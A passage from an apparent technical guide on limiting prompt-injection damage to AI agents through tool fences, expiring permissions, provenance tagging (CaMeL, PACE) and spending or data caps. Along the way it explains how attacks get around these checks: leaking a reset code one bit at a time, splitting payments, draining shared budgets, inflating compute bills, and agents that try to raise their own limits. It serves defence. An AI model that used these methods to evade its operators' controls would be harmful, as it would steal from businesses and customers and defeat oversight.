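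A complete fence would make the shop's agent nearly useless, because it does almost all its work after reading a stranger's email. With a partial fence, the monitor can withdraw the search tool before the agent opens the email, because the shop's software has already looked up the verified sender's orders. The agent still needs its refund and reply tools, so the theorem doesn't cover this arrangement, but a stranger's email could no longer start a search through other customers' orders. A complete fence suits jobs in which the agent has nothing risky to do after reading, such as summarising suppliers' web pages for the shop's staff.

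### Early, middle and late fences

A plan can also withdraw authority in a separate step, which Dongol calls a lock. Suppose an agent has to read an untrusted email and a secret, and it has a tool for sending messages. The plan can lock the sending tool at three points.

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected call could send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read email, read secret, lock | The secret and anything already in memory |
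| Middle | Read email, lock, read secret | Anything already in memory |
| Early | Lock, read email, read secret | Nothing |

If an agent reads an attacker's email and then a secret, blocking it from sending data only after both reads is too late, because the model can obey the email and send the secret before the block takes effect. Blocking sending between the two reads protects the secret, but agents often begin a task with data from earlier sessions, and an injected call can send that data after the agent reads the email and before the block. Only blocking sending before the agent reads the email prevents both leaks.

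Meta recommends a shortcut in which an agent may start by browsing the web without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems once it permanently loses the ability to communicate. Because the agent can still communicate while it browses, this is safe only if its memory contains nothing private when it starts. A developer who checks only the connected systems could easily overlook private data in the agent's saved notes.

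### When the agent may have its tools back

The theorem requires the monitor never to return the withdrawn tools, which is impractical for an agent that handles requests all day. Dongol shows that returning them when the user makes a new request is unsafe if the earlier email is still in the conversation. Because the new request comes from a trusted person, it restores the sending tool, and the model can then follow the instruction in that email.

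The monitor should restore the agent's tools only when it starts a fresh session that contains none of the old untrusted text. A second version of the theorem covers this arrangement even if the agent runs forever, as long as the model can't follow injected instructions indefinitely without returning to its plan.

Starting a new chat window may not be enough, because a fresh session has to clear everything the model retains from the untrusted text, including saved notes that it will load later. McKerchar describes a poisoned entry in an agent's memory as a back door that opens in every session. If the shop started a new session for each customer email, but the agent kept a file of notes and read it at the start of each session, instructions in one email could still reach the next customer's session.

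### What the proof leaves out

The biggest gap concerns the most familiar kind of agent, in which the model chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one, as in the shop's loop. These agents have no plan fixed in advance, so there is no reference agent to compare with, and Dongol excludes them from the framework. If a fence is put on such an agent, the monitor still refuses the withdrawn tools, but there is no definition of the disclosures that the task itself requires, and therefore no proof about what the remaining tools may leak.

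The framework also excludes harmful actions that leak nothing, such as stealing $640 from the shop or deleting a database. A fence can stop them if the monitor withdraws the refund or deletion tool, but a verdict of "relatively secure" doesn't guarantee that the agent won't misuse a tool it still has. Other exclusions are systems of several agents, malicious tool descriptions, planner mistakes, and tools whose answer depends on the question, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

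If an injection runs a whole program, then even without making any call of its own, that program could copy a secret into a variable that the plan later sends to an outsider. The fence protects against this only if the program runs in a sandbox that discards its changes.

Dongol used the same method to judge 25 small example agents, including some that rely on budgets, allow-lists or approvals. An agent's verdict may change if its tools change. If the agent's plan already sends a secret to the attacker, an injection that sends the same secret by another route leaks nothing extra. But if the operator removes the tool that the plan uses to send the secret, the injected message becomes an extra leak. Operators therefore can't assume that removing another tool will improve the verdict, even though it never adds to what the attacker can do.

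### Permissions that end with the job

A fence withdraws a tool because of what the agent has read, but an operator can also withdraw a permission because the agent has finished the work that required it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which does this for coding agents. The title refers to a temporary permission that the agent can still use after the reason for it has gone.

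PORTICO starts from a written contract that lists the agent's initial permissions, the extra permissions it may request, the events that end them, and the actions that are always forbidden. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a user asks the agent to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to a second file.

1. **Start.** The agent can use the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. It asks to read some packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses because the contract doesn't mention them.
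2. **Request.** The agent asks for access to the second file. The contract lists this file as one that the agent may need later. The request changes nothing by itself, and the agent can't add a new rule by giving a persuasive reason.
3. **Grant.** PORTICO creates handles, which are references that work only for this file, for reading or writing, and during this stage of the task.
4. **Use.** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles, and PORTICO checks each call.
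5. **Closure.** The tests pass, which the contract names as the end of this stage. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the tools offered to the model.
6. **Rejection.** If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

The agent may still have the file's name, but the name doesn't give it access. That requires a new grant, which PORTICO issues only after a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of another stage.

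Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same times but never revoked them. Both systems did equally well on the tasks and made identical decisions until closure. After closure, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a permission, while the other system allowed all 10. In a separate test, six forbidden writes all succeeded without revocation, and none succeeded under PORTICO.

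These results follow almost directly from the design, as with ScopeGate's list of accounts. They confirm that the code works and that closing the grants didn't disrupt these tasks. They don't measure how often a real attack would need an expired permission. An attacker whose injection arrives while the grant is open can misuse the second file immediately, and a redirected agent might keep the grant open by making sure the tests fail. The event that closes the grant is safer if it doesn't depend on anything the agent can edit.

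PORTICO also doesn't clear the conversation when it closes a grant. If a person later approves access to the same file, the agent could then act on an instruction it read during the first grant. Combining temporary grants with Dongol's rule about fresh sessions would fix this, but the agent would have to reread its trusted material.

### Keeping the tools and tracking the data

Many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on something it has just read, and a fence blocks these tasks completely. The main alternative is to leave the tools available and tag each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients. Software then checks the tags before each tool call.

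CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a manager who asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One applicant has hidden an instruction in the database to email everyone's details to an outside address. For a single agent, CaMeL would handle the request as follows.

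1. **Planning.** A planning model receives the manager's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the applicants' data. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. **Fetching.** An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the records and stores them in a variable. The planning model never receives the contents, so it can't obey the hidden instruction.
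3. **Reading.** A separate "quarantined" model receives the records and writes the summary. It may well obey the instruction, but it has no tools, so the worst it can do is write a false or misleading summary.
4. **Tagging.** The interpreter tags the summary with its sources and permitted readers, based on the records that went into it.
5. **Checking.** Before the message goes out, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these policies are small Python functions. One of them could refuse to send the summary if Julie didn't have permission to read applicants' records.

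When the interpreter combines two values *x* and *y* into *z*, the usual rule for the tags is

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

A value computed from two others has the sources of both, and only people who may read both may read it. If only the hiring team may read the applicants' records and only the finance department may read a salary table, a summary of both can go only to someone in both groups.

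The plan prevents untrusted text from adding a new tool call, but the tags are still needed to protect the calls already in the plan. An injection could make the quarantined model copy a secret into a message that the plan was going to send anyway, and only a check on the tags would stop it.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, because data can lose its untrusted status when it passes from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues split the applicant task among a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The coordinator put the finished summary in a sentence asking the notification agent to send it. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added an email to the outside address.

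The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model gets the request to send a summary but not the summary itself, and the tags travel with the data. In tests across five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. None of the agents had policies on data, so the figures measure only how well the separation protected the plans. Agents completed fewer legitimate tasks with multi-CaMeL, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

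The low figure for separate CaMeL agents shouldn't reassure builders of such a system, because it is an average over a fixed set of attacks, and the applicant example shows that an attacker who understands the system's structure can succeed.

### FIDES and PACE

FIDES, another system from 2025, labels messages and tool results by how trustworthy and how confidential they are, and doesn't require a complete program in advance. It allows a sensitive call only if the decision to make it is based on trusted input. Dongol points out that if a single label covers the whole conversation, this policy is the same as a fence, because one untrusted email lowers the label for everything that follows. With finer labels, the agent can keep using a tool for decisions that the email didn't affect.

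*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model plan freely even with untrusted text in its conversation, and checks each call immediately before it runs. One check traces whether private data or untrusted text could have influenced an unsafe action. If so, PACE tries to stop that influence, usually by blocking the call. The other check, a form of per-call authorization, compares what the call would do with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request.

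Tracing where data came from is harder in PACE than in CaMeL. CaMeL's interpreter moves the data itself, so it can track the inputs of every value. In PACE, the model reads a document and writes new arguments, and the software has to work out where they came from by comparing them with values it has already recorded. It recognises some standard encodings, but it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

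A path check alone also blocks far too much. In an experiment with Qwen-3.8-27B, the agent completed 76.8% of a set of AgentDojo tasks without any defence, 13.6% with only the path check, and 64.6% with only the authorization check. No attack succeeded with either check alone. The version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested therefore lets the authorization check restore calls that the path check blocked. This keeps the agent useful, but the proof that untrusted data can't reach an unsafe action applies only to a stricter version that never restores such calls. The experiment suggests that deciding what the user authorised contributes more to PACE's security than tracing the data does.

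### Attack success and completed tasks

Li and colleagues ran CaMeL and PACE on AgentDojo with three 2026 models. For each combination of system and model, the table shows the success rate of the group of attacks that worked best.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | None | 48.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | CaMeL | 0.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | PACE | 0% | 59.7% |
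| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | CaMeL | 28.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | PACE | 5.1% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | None | 100% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% |

CaMeL's rates of 28% and 36% are surprisingly high for a design in which injected text can't add a call to the plan, and far above the 0.2% that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured. The lack of data policies can't fully explain the higher rates, because Peters-Gill and colleagues had none either. The two teams used different tasks and attacks, and Li and colleagues set up CaMeL themselves to compare it with their own system, so it would be unwise to treat either team's result as CaMeL's true rate.

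The comparison with FIDES is even harder to interpret. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded 40.5% of the time with FIDES and 19.0% without it, and the agent with FIDES completed no legitimate tasks. It is unclear how a system that only refuses calls could double the number of successful attacks, so the way Li and colleagues adapted FIDES to web browsing may be partly responsible.

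The drop in completed tasks is probably a more reliable finding than the differences in security, because it follows from how the systems work. CaMeL did worst on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. It completed none of them with two of the models and 3.8% with the third, whereas undefended agents completed 63–75%. A planning model can't write a full program for "deal with whatever this email asks" without reading the email. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks also succeed much more often on tasks like this, where the user lets the document determine what the agent does.

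PACE did better on AgentDyn, where its task completion rate was within about three percentage points of the undefended agents' rate. On a smaller selection of AgentDyn tasks, though, it cut completion from 66.7% to 33.3%, so its effect on completion depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

None of the figures in the table come from attackers who adapted to the defence. Ma and colleagues built an automated attacker that rewrites its text knowing only whether earlier attempts worked. It raised attack success against one filter, PIGuard, from zero to 28.0%, but some of the defences that restrict actions remained effective. Li and colleagues ran a smaller search of this kind on 30 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker wanted something outside the user's request. The attacker succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, but with only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE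 could be as high as 11.4%.

Few standard products offer any of this yet. McKerchar, citing research from April 2026, found that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot agent, had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern behind it. A company that wants provenance tags will probably have to build its own system for a task narrow enough that someone can write and test the policies.

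### A leak through a branch

Tags can miss information revealed by an agent's choice of output. Suppose a plan gives an email and the user's private notes to a quarantined model and asks whether the email is a meeting request. The agent replies "1" if the answer is yes and "0" otherwise. Both replies were written into the plan before the agent read anything, so their tags show nothing private and the policy allows them.

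The attacker can use the email to tell the quarantined model to base its answer on the notes instead, for example on whether a reset code in them is above 500,000. Each message passes the check, but the reply reveals one fact about the code. If the attacker can send more emails and get a reply to each, every answer can halve the remaining possibilities. Twenty answers are enough to identify any six-digit code, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

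Dongol proved that this design leaks even with tags modelled on CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, in which a value inherits tags from the conditions that led to it. There, the "1" and the "0" would both carry the tags of the private notes, and a policy could block them. Dongol hasn't yet analysed the strict mode, which would also block honest replies whenever the decision to send them depended on private data. A planner can often avoid the problem more easily by giving the quarantined model only the email, so that its answer can't depend on the notes.

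## Sizing limits on actions and money

Argument checks, fences and provenance tags all permit some harmful calls, and an attacker who finds one that takes money can use it repeatedly. A budget limits the total loss by capping how many actions an agent may take, how quickly it may take them, or how much money they may move. Software can count these reliably, so the hard part is choosing the limit. A limit under which an agent's mistakes lose almost no money can let an attacker who controls the agent take thousands of times as much.

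### A limit sized for mistakes

Suppose an agent has the same small chance *h* of making a harmful error in each action, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance of completing *K* actions without an error is (1 − *h*)ᴷ, so

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ.

An operator who will accept a chance *ε* of an error before a person next checks the work can solve this for *K*:

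*K* ≤ ln(1 − *ε*) / ln(1 − *h*).

With a per-action error rate of *h* = 0.001 and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is 51 actions. The chance of at least one error is 4.97% after 51 actions and 5.07% after 52. If a better model halves the error rate, the limit rises to 102.

This is a reasonable way to limit a confused agent, but an attacker breaks both assumptions. Once the model obeys an injected instruction, the chance that its next action is harmful no longer depends on *h*, and one instruction can cause a series of harmful actions. The attacker also chooses the amounts and the timing, and could, for example, have the agent issue the largest permitted refunds on a Friday evening.

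If each action is a refund of up to $100, a limit of 51 lets an attacker take $5,100. If the agent's own errors cost $40 each, the expected loss from mistakes over the same 51 refunds is about $2. An operator who follows the formula and raises the limit to 102 after switching to the better model doubles the amount an attacker can take.

### The most an attacker can take

Many rate limits work like a bucket that holds at most *b* permits. Software adds *r* permits a day until the bucket is full, and each action uses one. When the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait. The hourly deletion cap that Anthropic's engineers adopted after their cleanup agent's accident works this way.

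Suppose an attack starts and someone stops the agent *T* days later. The bucket held at most *b* permits at the start and gained at most *rT* afterwards. The agent can't use permits that were never there, so

actions before detection ≤ *b* + *rT*.

An attacker reaches this bound by starting when the bucket is full and using every new permit as it arrives. The bound holds however easily the model obeys injected instructions. If each action can move at most *m* dollars, and the attack reaches *n* agents with a bucket each, then

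worst-case loss = *n* × *m* × (*b* + *rT*).

In a busier version of the shop, each of the 20 agents issues about 50 refunds a day, and no refund may exceed $100. Each bucket holds 50 permits and gains 50 a day. If an attacker edits a page that all 20 agents read and the shop notices after three days, each agent could have issued up to 50 + 50 × 3 = 200 refunds, worth up to $20,000. Together, the agents could have paid out up to $400,000, provided the shop had that much in refundable orders.

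Ordinary work over the same three days includes 3,000 refunds. If 0.1% of them are wrong and each error costs $40, the expected loss is $120. The worst case is more than 3,000 times larger, so a manager who judged these limits only by the error record would think them much safer than they are.

*T* runs until someone takes away the agent's authority, so an alert that nobody reads over the weekend doesn't shorten it. Bucket size and refill rate protect against different attacks. A smaller bucket with the same refill rate limits a sudden burst of actions but doesn't slow a sustained attack.

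| Bucket | Worst case, first hour | Worst case, three days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 permits, 50 more a day | $104,000 | $400,000 |
| 5 permits, 50 more a day | $14,000 | $310,000 |

The small bucket greatly reduces how much an attacker can take quickly, but it does little against one who takes money slowly. It also delays customers when several ask for refunds at once.

These formulas work for limiting harms that add up, such as payments and deletions. They do little against information theft, because one permitted email can carry a whole customer list. A limit on leaks therefore has to be set in bits instead of messages.

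### One cap for the whole account

The number of agents is the easiest factor to remove from the formula. If the payment account caps total spending, all 20 agents share one limit, and adding another agent doesn't raise the worst-case loss.

| Limit | Worst case over three days |
|---|---|
| A separate limit for each of 20 agents | $400,000 |
| One shared cap of $10,000, with $10,000 more each day | $40,000 |
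| One shared cap of $10,000, with no refill | $10,000 |

A shared cap also leaves less of the allowance unused, because a busy agent can use what the others don't. If the shop divided $10,000 equally among its 20 agents, each could issue only five $100 refunds, even if the other 19 issued none.

The software has to check the account's total and record the new payment in a single step. Suppose the agents have spent $9,900 and two of them request $100 refunds at the same time. If the software reads the total for both requests before recording either, it will approve both and exceed the cap. This will happen more often as the number of agents grows, and an attacker can cause it deliberately.

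An attacker can still get an agent to make a bad purchase under a spending cap, because the cap limits only the amount spent.

### Working back from a tolerable loss

It is better to begin with the largest loss the shop can accept, *L*, and work out the limits from that. For a shared cap of *C* dollars that gains *R* dollars a day, the requirement is

*C* + *RT* ≤ *L*.

If the full cap refills every day, *R* equals *C*, and the largest safe cap is *L* / (1 + *T*). For a tolerable loss of $10,000, that gives:

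| Time to stop an attack | Largest daily cap |
|---|---|
| Three days | $2,500 |
| One day | $5,000 |
| Four hours | About $8,570 |

Faster detection therefore lets the shop set a higher cap at the same risk. If 20 agents have separate limits, *b* + 3*r* can be no more than 5 for each, which is too low to run a support desk. For example, a bucket of two permits that gains one a day would already reach that maximum.

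Even the shared cap may be too small for ordinary refunds. If they average $40, the busier shop pays out $40,000 a day, and a $10,000 daily cap would block three quarters of that. Raising the cap to $40,000 would allow these refunds but increase the three-day worst case to $160,000.

The shop has a better option if it can confirm some refunds without relying on the agent. Suppose the warehouse scans returned goods, and these returns account for 80% of refunds by value. The shop's software can pay those refunds to the card used for the purchase, without counting them towards the agent's cap. An attacker who can only write text can't produce a warehouse scan. The agent handles the remaining $8,000 a day, which fits under a $10,000 cap that staff renew each morning after checking the previous day's refunds. The worst-case loss is $10,000 if the first check finds the fraud, plus another $10,000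 for each morning the check misses it.

### A theft and a mistake

The same cap on how much money an agent can move can limit losses from both attacks and errors. In the Bankrbot theft, an attacker took about $150,000 through an agent that makes cryptocurrency transactions on request. Another cryptocurrency agent, Lobstar Wilde, lost roughly $450,000 by mistake.

If each wallet had capped total transfers at $5,000 until its owner renewed the limit, neither loss could have exceeded that amount, which is about 3% of the theft and 1% of the mistake. This would have worked without the wallet having to detect whether an attacker was involved. A cap on single transfers would be weaker, because it can stop one enormous payment made in error but not a thief who sends many smaller ones.

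For tokens whose price moves quickly, the wallet should set the cap in dollars and take the price from a source the agent can't influence. A cap of 1,000 tokens allows ten times the loss if the price rises tenfold.

The comparison shows that a company worried only about its agent's arithmetic mistakes and one worried only about criminals could both reasonably choose the same limit. Two incidents can't establish that mistakes generally cost more than thefts.

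### Splitting a large payment

The simplest way around a limit on each payment is to split a large payment into several smaller ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* with simulated transfers and a daily limit of 500. In some runs the agent divided a payment above the limit into smaller transfers, and in others it tried to raise the limit.

The team compared three defences. One was a conventional access rule that judged each step separately. Another was a second language model that judged whether to allow the action. The third was their own system, ePCA, which translates each proposed action into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether the resulting state would break a fixed rule. For a transfer of amount *a*, the relevant rule is

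total already sent + *a* ≤ 500.

If an agent has sent 300 and tries to send another 300, ePCA blocks the second transfer because the total of 600 would exceed the limit, even though each transfer is below it. Another rule allows only someone with a privilege level of at least 10 to change the limit, so the agent, whose level is 1, cannot change it.

Five models completed the test. With four of them, the rule that checked each step separately blocked only half the attacks. The model acting as judge blocked between 43% and 100%, depending on which model proposed the transfers. ePCA blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate sequence. The judge took about 15 seconds per decision, while the solver took less than half a millisecond.

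Wu and colleagues present these cases as illustrations of the mechanism. The perfect score follows from the design, because a program that adds up transfers correctly will detect when the total passes 500. Most of the protection comes from keeping the running total, which a few lines of ordinary code can do without a solver. The attempts to raise the limit show why the agent's credentials must not let it edit its own budget.

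The running total must also cover every way the agent can pay out money. If the shop limits refunds and vouchers separately, an attacker can use up both limits. The system must also check for negative amounts, because an unchecked payment of −$500 would lower the total and let an attacker steal another $500.

### Spreading the payment among helpers and sessions

An attacker who can't split a payment over time may be able to split it among several identities. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, warns that colluding agents can each obey their own limits while together spending far more than anyone intended. Customers can do the same by opening several accounts at the shop. A cap on total spending from the payment account stops both because it applies no matter who requests the payment.

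Agents that delegate work need a further rule. If every new helper agent starts with a fresh budget, an agent can multiply its allowance by creating helpers. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, prevents this by making budgets narrower at each step. A helper's ceiling can't be higher than its parent's, and the helper inherits whatever its parent has already spent. Hence

helper's ceiling − helper's recorded spending ≤ parent's ceiling − parent's recorded spending.

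Suppose an agent with a $1,000 ceiling has spent $400 and gives a job to a helper with an $800 ceiling. The agent's $400 counts toward the helper's ceiling, so the helper can spend only $400, while the agent has $600 left. The same calculation applies if the helper creates another helper.

Muruaga's budgets limit spending, irreversible effects, computing costs and the number of times a job can be passed on. Each resource has a score from 0 to 1 for the damage it could cause, and an agent can use only resources whose score fits within its remaining damage budget. Muruaga proves that an agent given a job never has access to a larger set of resources than the agent that passed it on. In 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, the software made the expected decision every time.

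The theorem compares each helper with its own parent, and so it doesn't by itself limit what several helpers spend together. If the agent above creates ten helpers at once, and each starts with the same $400 on its record, each has $400 left and together they could spend $4,000. To prevent this, the operator needs either a single balance that every helper draws on or a rule that

the sum of the helpers' allowances ≤ the parent's remaining budget.

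Sessions create a similar loophole. Muruaga tried 24 variants of attacks designed by someone who knew the system, and 23 failed. The other one split the attack across sessions, and it worked because the system keeps a separate action history for each one. In the shop, a fence works best if every customer email starts a new session, but a per-session budget would then reset with every email. The agent's memory should still be cleared after each session, but the record of its spending should stay with the payment account.

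### Waiting for the refill

A limit that refills doesn't cap the total loss if nobody notices the attack. With a $10,000 cap that refills daily, an attacker who goes undetected for 30 days can take the initial $10,000 plus 30 refills, or $310,000 in total.

Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, give a clear example of a bound with this weakness. APEX controls an agent's payments for online services. A service replies to an unpaid request with its price, and the agent asks APEX to pay. APEX then checks a limit of $10 per request and $100 per day before settling the payment and issuing a token that works once. If every accepted cost is zero or more and the check always comes before the payment, then

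the sum of accepted payments in one day ≤ $100.

A $100 daily limit caps losses at $100 × *D* over *D* calendar days, however the agent behaves. But an attacker can spend $100 just before the daily reset and another $100 just after it, taking $200 within a few minutes. Applying the limit to every 24-hour period would prevent this, though the attacker could still take up to $100 each day.

A second cap that doesn't refill solves the problem. The shop could allow $10,000 a day but no more than $25,000 in total before someone reconciles the refunds with its order records. With the non-refilling cap written as *M*, the worst case becomes

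the smaller of *C* + *RT* and *M*.

In the 30-day example, the loss falls from $310,000 to $25,000, provided staff do the reconciliation properly. If they renew the allowance without checking whenever it runs out, it becomes another refilling limit.

### Using up the budget to block real work

An attacker can also target the moment when the budget runs out. Dongol analyses a small example of this, called Budget Race, with the same machine-checked methods used for the fence theorem. Alice's agent again has her password reset code in its memory and sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, but it may now send only one message per run.

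1. The attacker sends a genuine meeting request that also asks for the reset code.
2. The model obeys the injected instruction before the plan reaches its own reply.
3. The injected message sends the reset code and uses up the budget.
4. The monitor blocks the planned reply, because the agent has already sent its one message.

The budget worked as specified, and the agent sent only one message. But the budget didn't control which message the agent sent, so Alice lost both her secret and her reply.

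In a companion example called Budget First, the agent sends the calendar before it reads the attacker's email. This uses up the budget before the untrusted text arrives, so the monitor blocks every injected message, regardless of its contents or timing. Dongol proves this for all injections that use the sending tool. An injected call to another tool could still leak information if the attacker can see that call.

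Few jobs allow this order. The shop's agent, for example, has to read a complaint before it can reply. The shop can still get part of the benefit. Before the agent opens the email, the shop's software could set aside one reply to the verified sender and a refund on that sender's order, up to the price paid. Other calls couldn't draw on this reserve, so an injected message to a stranger couldn't use up the customer's reply.

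A shared cap makes this kind of sabotage easier. One hundred refunds of $100 exhaust a $10,000 cap, and all other customers then have to wait for refunds. The attacker needn't receive any of the money, because refunds to the cards of satisfied customers count toward the cap just as stolen ones do.

This is a good reason to keep the smaller limits under the shared cap. If each agent has a bucket of 50 permits, one hijacked agent can use at most $5,000 straight away, which leaves half of the shared cap for the other agents. If each customer also has a limit of $200, emptying the shared cap takes at least 50 customer accounts with refundable orders. Neither limit helps much once an attacker controls all 20 agents and can refund every customer's order. The shared cap then limits the loss by stopping all refunds, which costs most shops less than letting the fraudulent ones continue.

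### Attacks that run up the computing bill

An agent can cost its operator money without making any payment, because operators usually pay for each token the model processes. The whole conversation goes back to the model after every tool call, so one long tool result adds to the cost of every later model call.

If the initial prompt has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *Q* tokens, the total input over *N* model calls is

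*N* × *P* + [*N*(*N* − 1) / 2] × *Q*.

With *P* = 1,000 and *Q* = 2,000, ten calls process 100,000 tokens and 20 calls process 400,000, so doubling the number of calls quadruples the input. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) found this quadratic pattern in all 3,000 multi-step agent plans it examined.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who increase an agent operator's costs. The attacker controls the results from one of the agent's existing tools, such as a document search. Each result looks plausible but contains padding and suggests that the answer continues on the next page. The agent keeps requesting pages, and its operator pays for all the accumulated padding with each request.

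The most expensive attack session cost $3.404 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine normal sessions. Of the 69 attack sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than $0.10. These sums are small, but repeating the most expensive attack 10,000 times would cost the operator about $34,000. The largest increase in processing was far greater than the increase in price, with one session's total input reaching 14,293 times the size of its first prompt.

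A limit on the number of requests handles this badly, as Besanson points out, because one very expensive request counts the same as a cheap one. Besanson's alternative forecasts the cost of each call before it runs and allows the call only if

forecast cost + safety margin ≤ remaining budget.

The margin is calculated from earlier forecasting errors. On real data, a margin designed to cover 95% of calls covered 95.2%, whereas one that assumed the errors followed a bell curve covered only 92%. Both figures depend on new calls resembling old ones, and an attacker can change that. To guard against an attacker, the software should set aside the most a call could cost, based on the length of the prompt and a fixed limit on the length of the answer. It can return the unused part afterwards.

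A hard limit keeps an agent within budget more reliably than a penalty for spending. In Besanson's simulations, spending exceeded the budget in 91.5% of runs with a penalty tuned to meet the budget on average, and in none with a gate that refused calls over the budget.

A hard limit prevents a large bill but leaves the task unfinished, so an attacker can still interrupt the work. Deleting old tool results would remove the padding, but the agent often needs those results. When they were deleted, agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that required them. With short summaries of the facts, written by ordinary code, agents completed 10 of 12 with one model provider and 11 of 12 with the other. On a separate set of tasks, keeping the full history cost 21% to 30% more than using summaries.

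Zhang and colleagues combine the summaries with limits on prompt size, growth, repeated calls and total spending. The software checks these before it sends anything back to the model. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay, although recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence. The team also audited 95 public repositories of MCP server and transport software and found only one that limited cost. The audit didn't cover the software that calls the model, which is a better place for this limit, so the result is only weak evidence that developers neglect it.

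### What ordinary usage can and can't tell an operator

The shop can use records of normal work to estimate how often a cap would interrupt that work. If its agents would have paid out more than $10,000 on 5 of the last 100 days, a $10,000 daily cap would have interrupted work on those five days. The shop can plot the number of interrupted days for every possible cap to see how much inconvenience each would cause.

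Uddin and colleagues' experiments show how large that inconvenience can be. With APEX's limits switched on, total spending across their tests fell from $550 to $400, but $100 of the $150 saved came from blocking normal requests. In the normal scenario, the agent made 20 requests at $10 each, so the $100 daily budget ran out after ten and APEX blocked the rest. In the overspending scenario, it made 15 requests, and APEX blocked only a third of them. The payments were simulated and the limits were arbitrary, so a real company could choose better ones. But the cap couldn't have distinguished the two scenarios, because it tracks only the amount spent, not the purpose.

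Usage records don't show how much the operator can afford to lose. Suppose two shops have identical refund histories, but one has $2 million in the bank and the other has $15,000. A $40,000 cap on refunds would interrupt the same amount of work at both. If an attacker used the whole cap, the first shop could absorb the loss, but the second would go bankrupt.

A company has to work out its tolerable loss from its finances, its obligations to customers and how much money it could realistically recover. It may not recover much from the agent's supplier. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a shop that paid $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, even if the supplier accepted responsibility for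 a $400,000 theft.

Hua and colleagues propose that suppliers instead deposit money in advance and pay a fixed sum when an agent's logs prove that it broke a stated promise, such as a spending limit. In tests on three benchmarks, their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The payout is the same however much the customer lost, and each session can produce only one payout per promise. A shop with this cover should still set its cap at a loss it could bear without the payout.

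## Limiting what information can leave

A cap on refunds works because every stolen dollar costs the shop the same amount, but the value of stolen information isn't proportional to its size. A password can be worth more than a million order records and takes up far less space.

### Why data limits miss small secrets

Suppose the shop lets its agents send out no more than 10 MB of data a day, and an agent starts copying the 2 GB customer database to the wrong server by mistake. The copy would take about 200 days, so the shop has plenty of time to notice. The limit also hinders an attacker who wants the entire database.

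But an attacker can pick something smaller. A 256-bit key, which a program can use to prove its identity to another, is only 32 bytes long. It fits in a single request, and more than 300,000 such keys fit within the daily limit. If the key opens the database, the attacker can then copy all 2 GB directly, bypassing the agent and its limit. An attacker who wants bulk data can also select which parts to take. The names and addresses of 50,000 customers, at 100 bytes per customer, come to 5 MB, which is half the daily limit.

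Lowering the limit doesn't solve this. To block the key, the shop would have to allow fewer than 32 bytes a day, which would also block ordinary replies, since even "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday." is 36 characters long. A data limit helps against accidents, but it can't protect a small secret from an agent that is allowed to send anything at all.

### Permitted destinations

A destination list names the network addresses that an agent may contact. The sandbox or proxy blocks all others, so an instruction to send a key to the attacker's own server fails, however short the key is. But the list doesn't limit what the agent sends to permitted services, so whoever writes it must trust each service with any data it receives.

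A permitted address can get a new owner, like the expired domain in O'Reilly's account of ForcedLeak. A permitted service can also store data for somebody else to collect. *Claude Pirate*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes this risk with Anthropic's file service, which keeps uploaded files available for later download. An agent may need such a service, and a list of permitted addresses doesn't distinguish between one customer's account there and another's.

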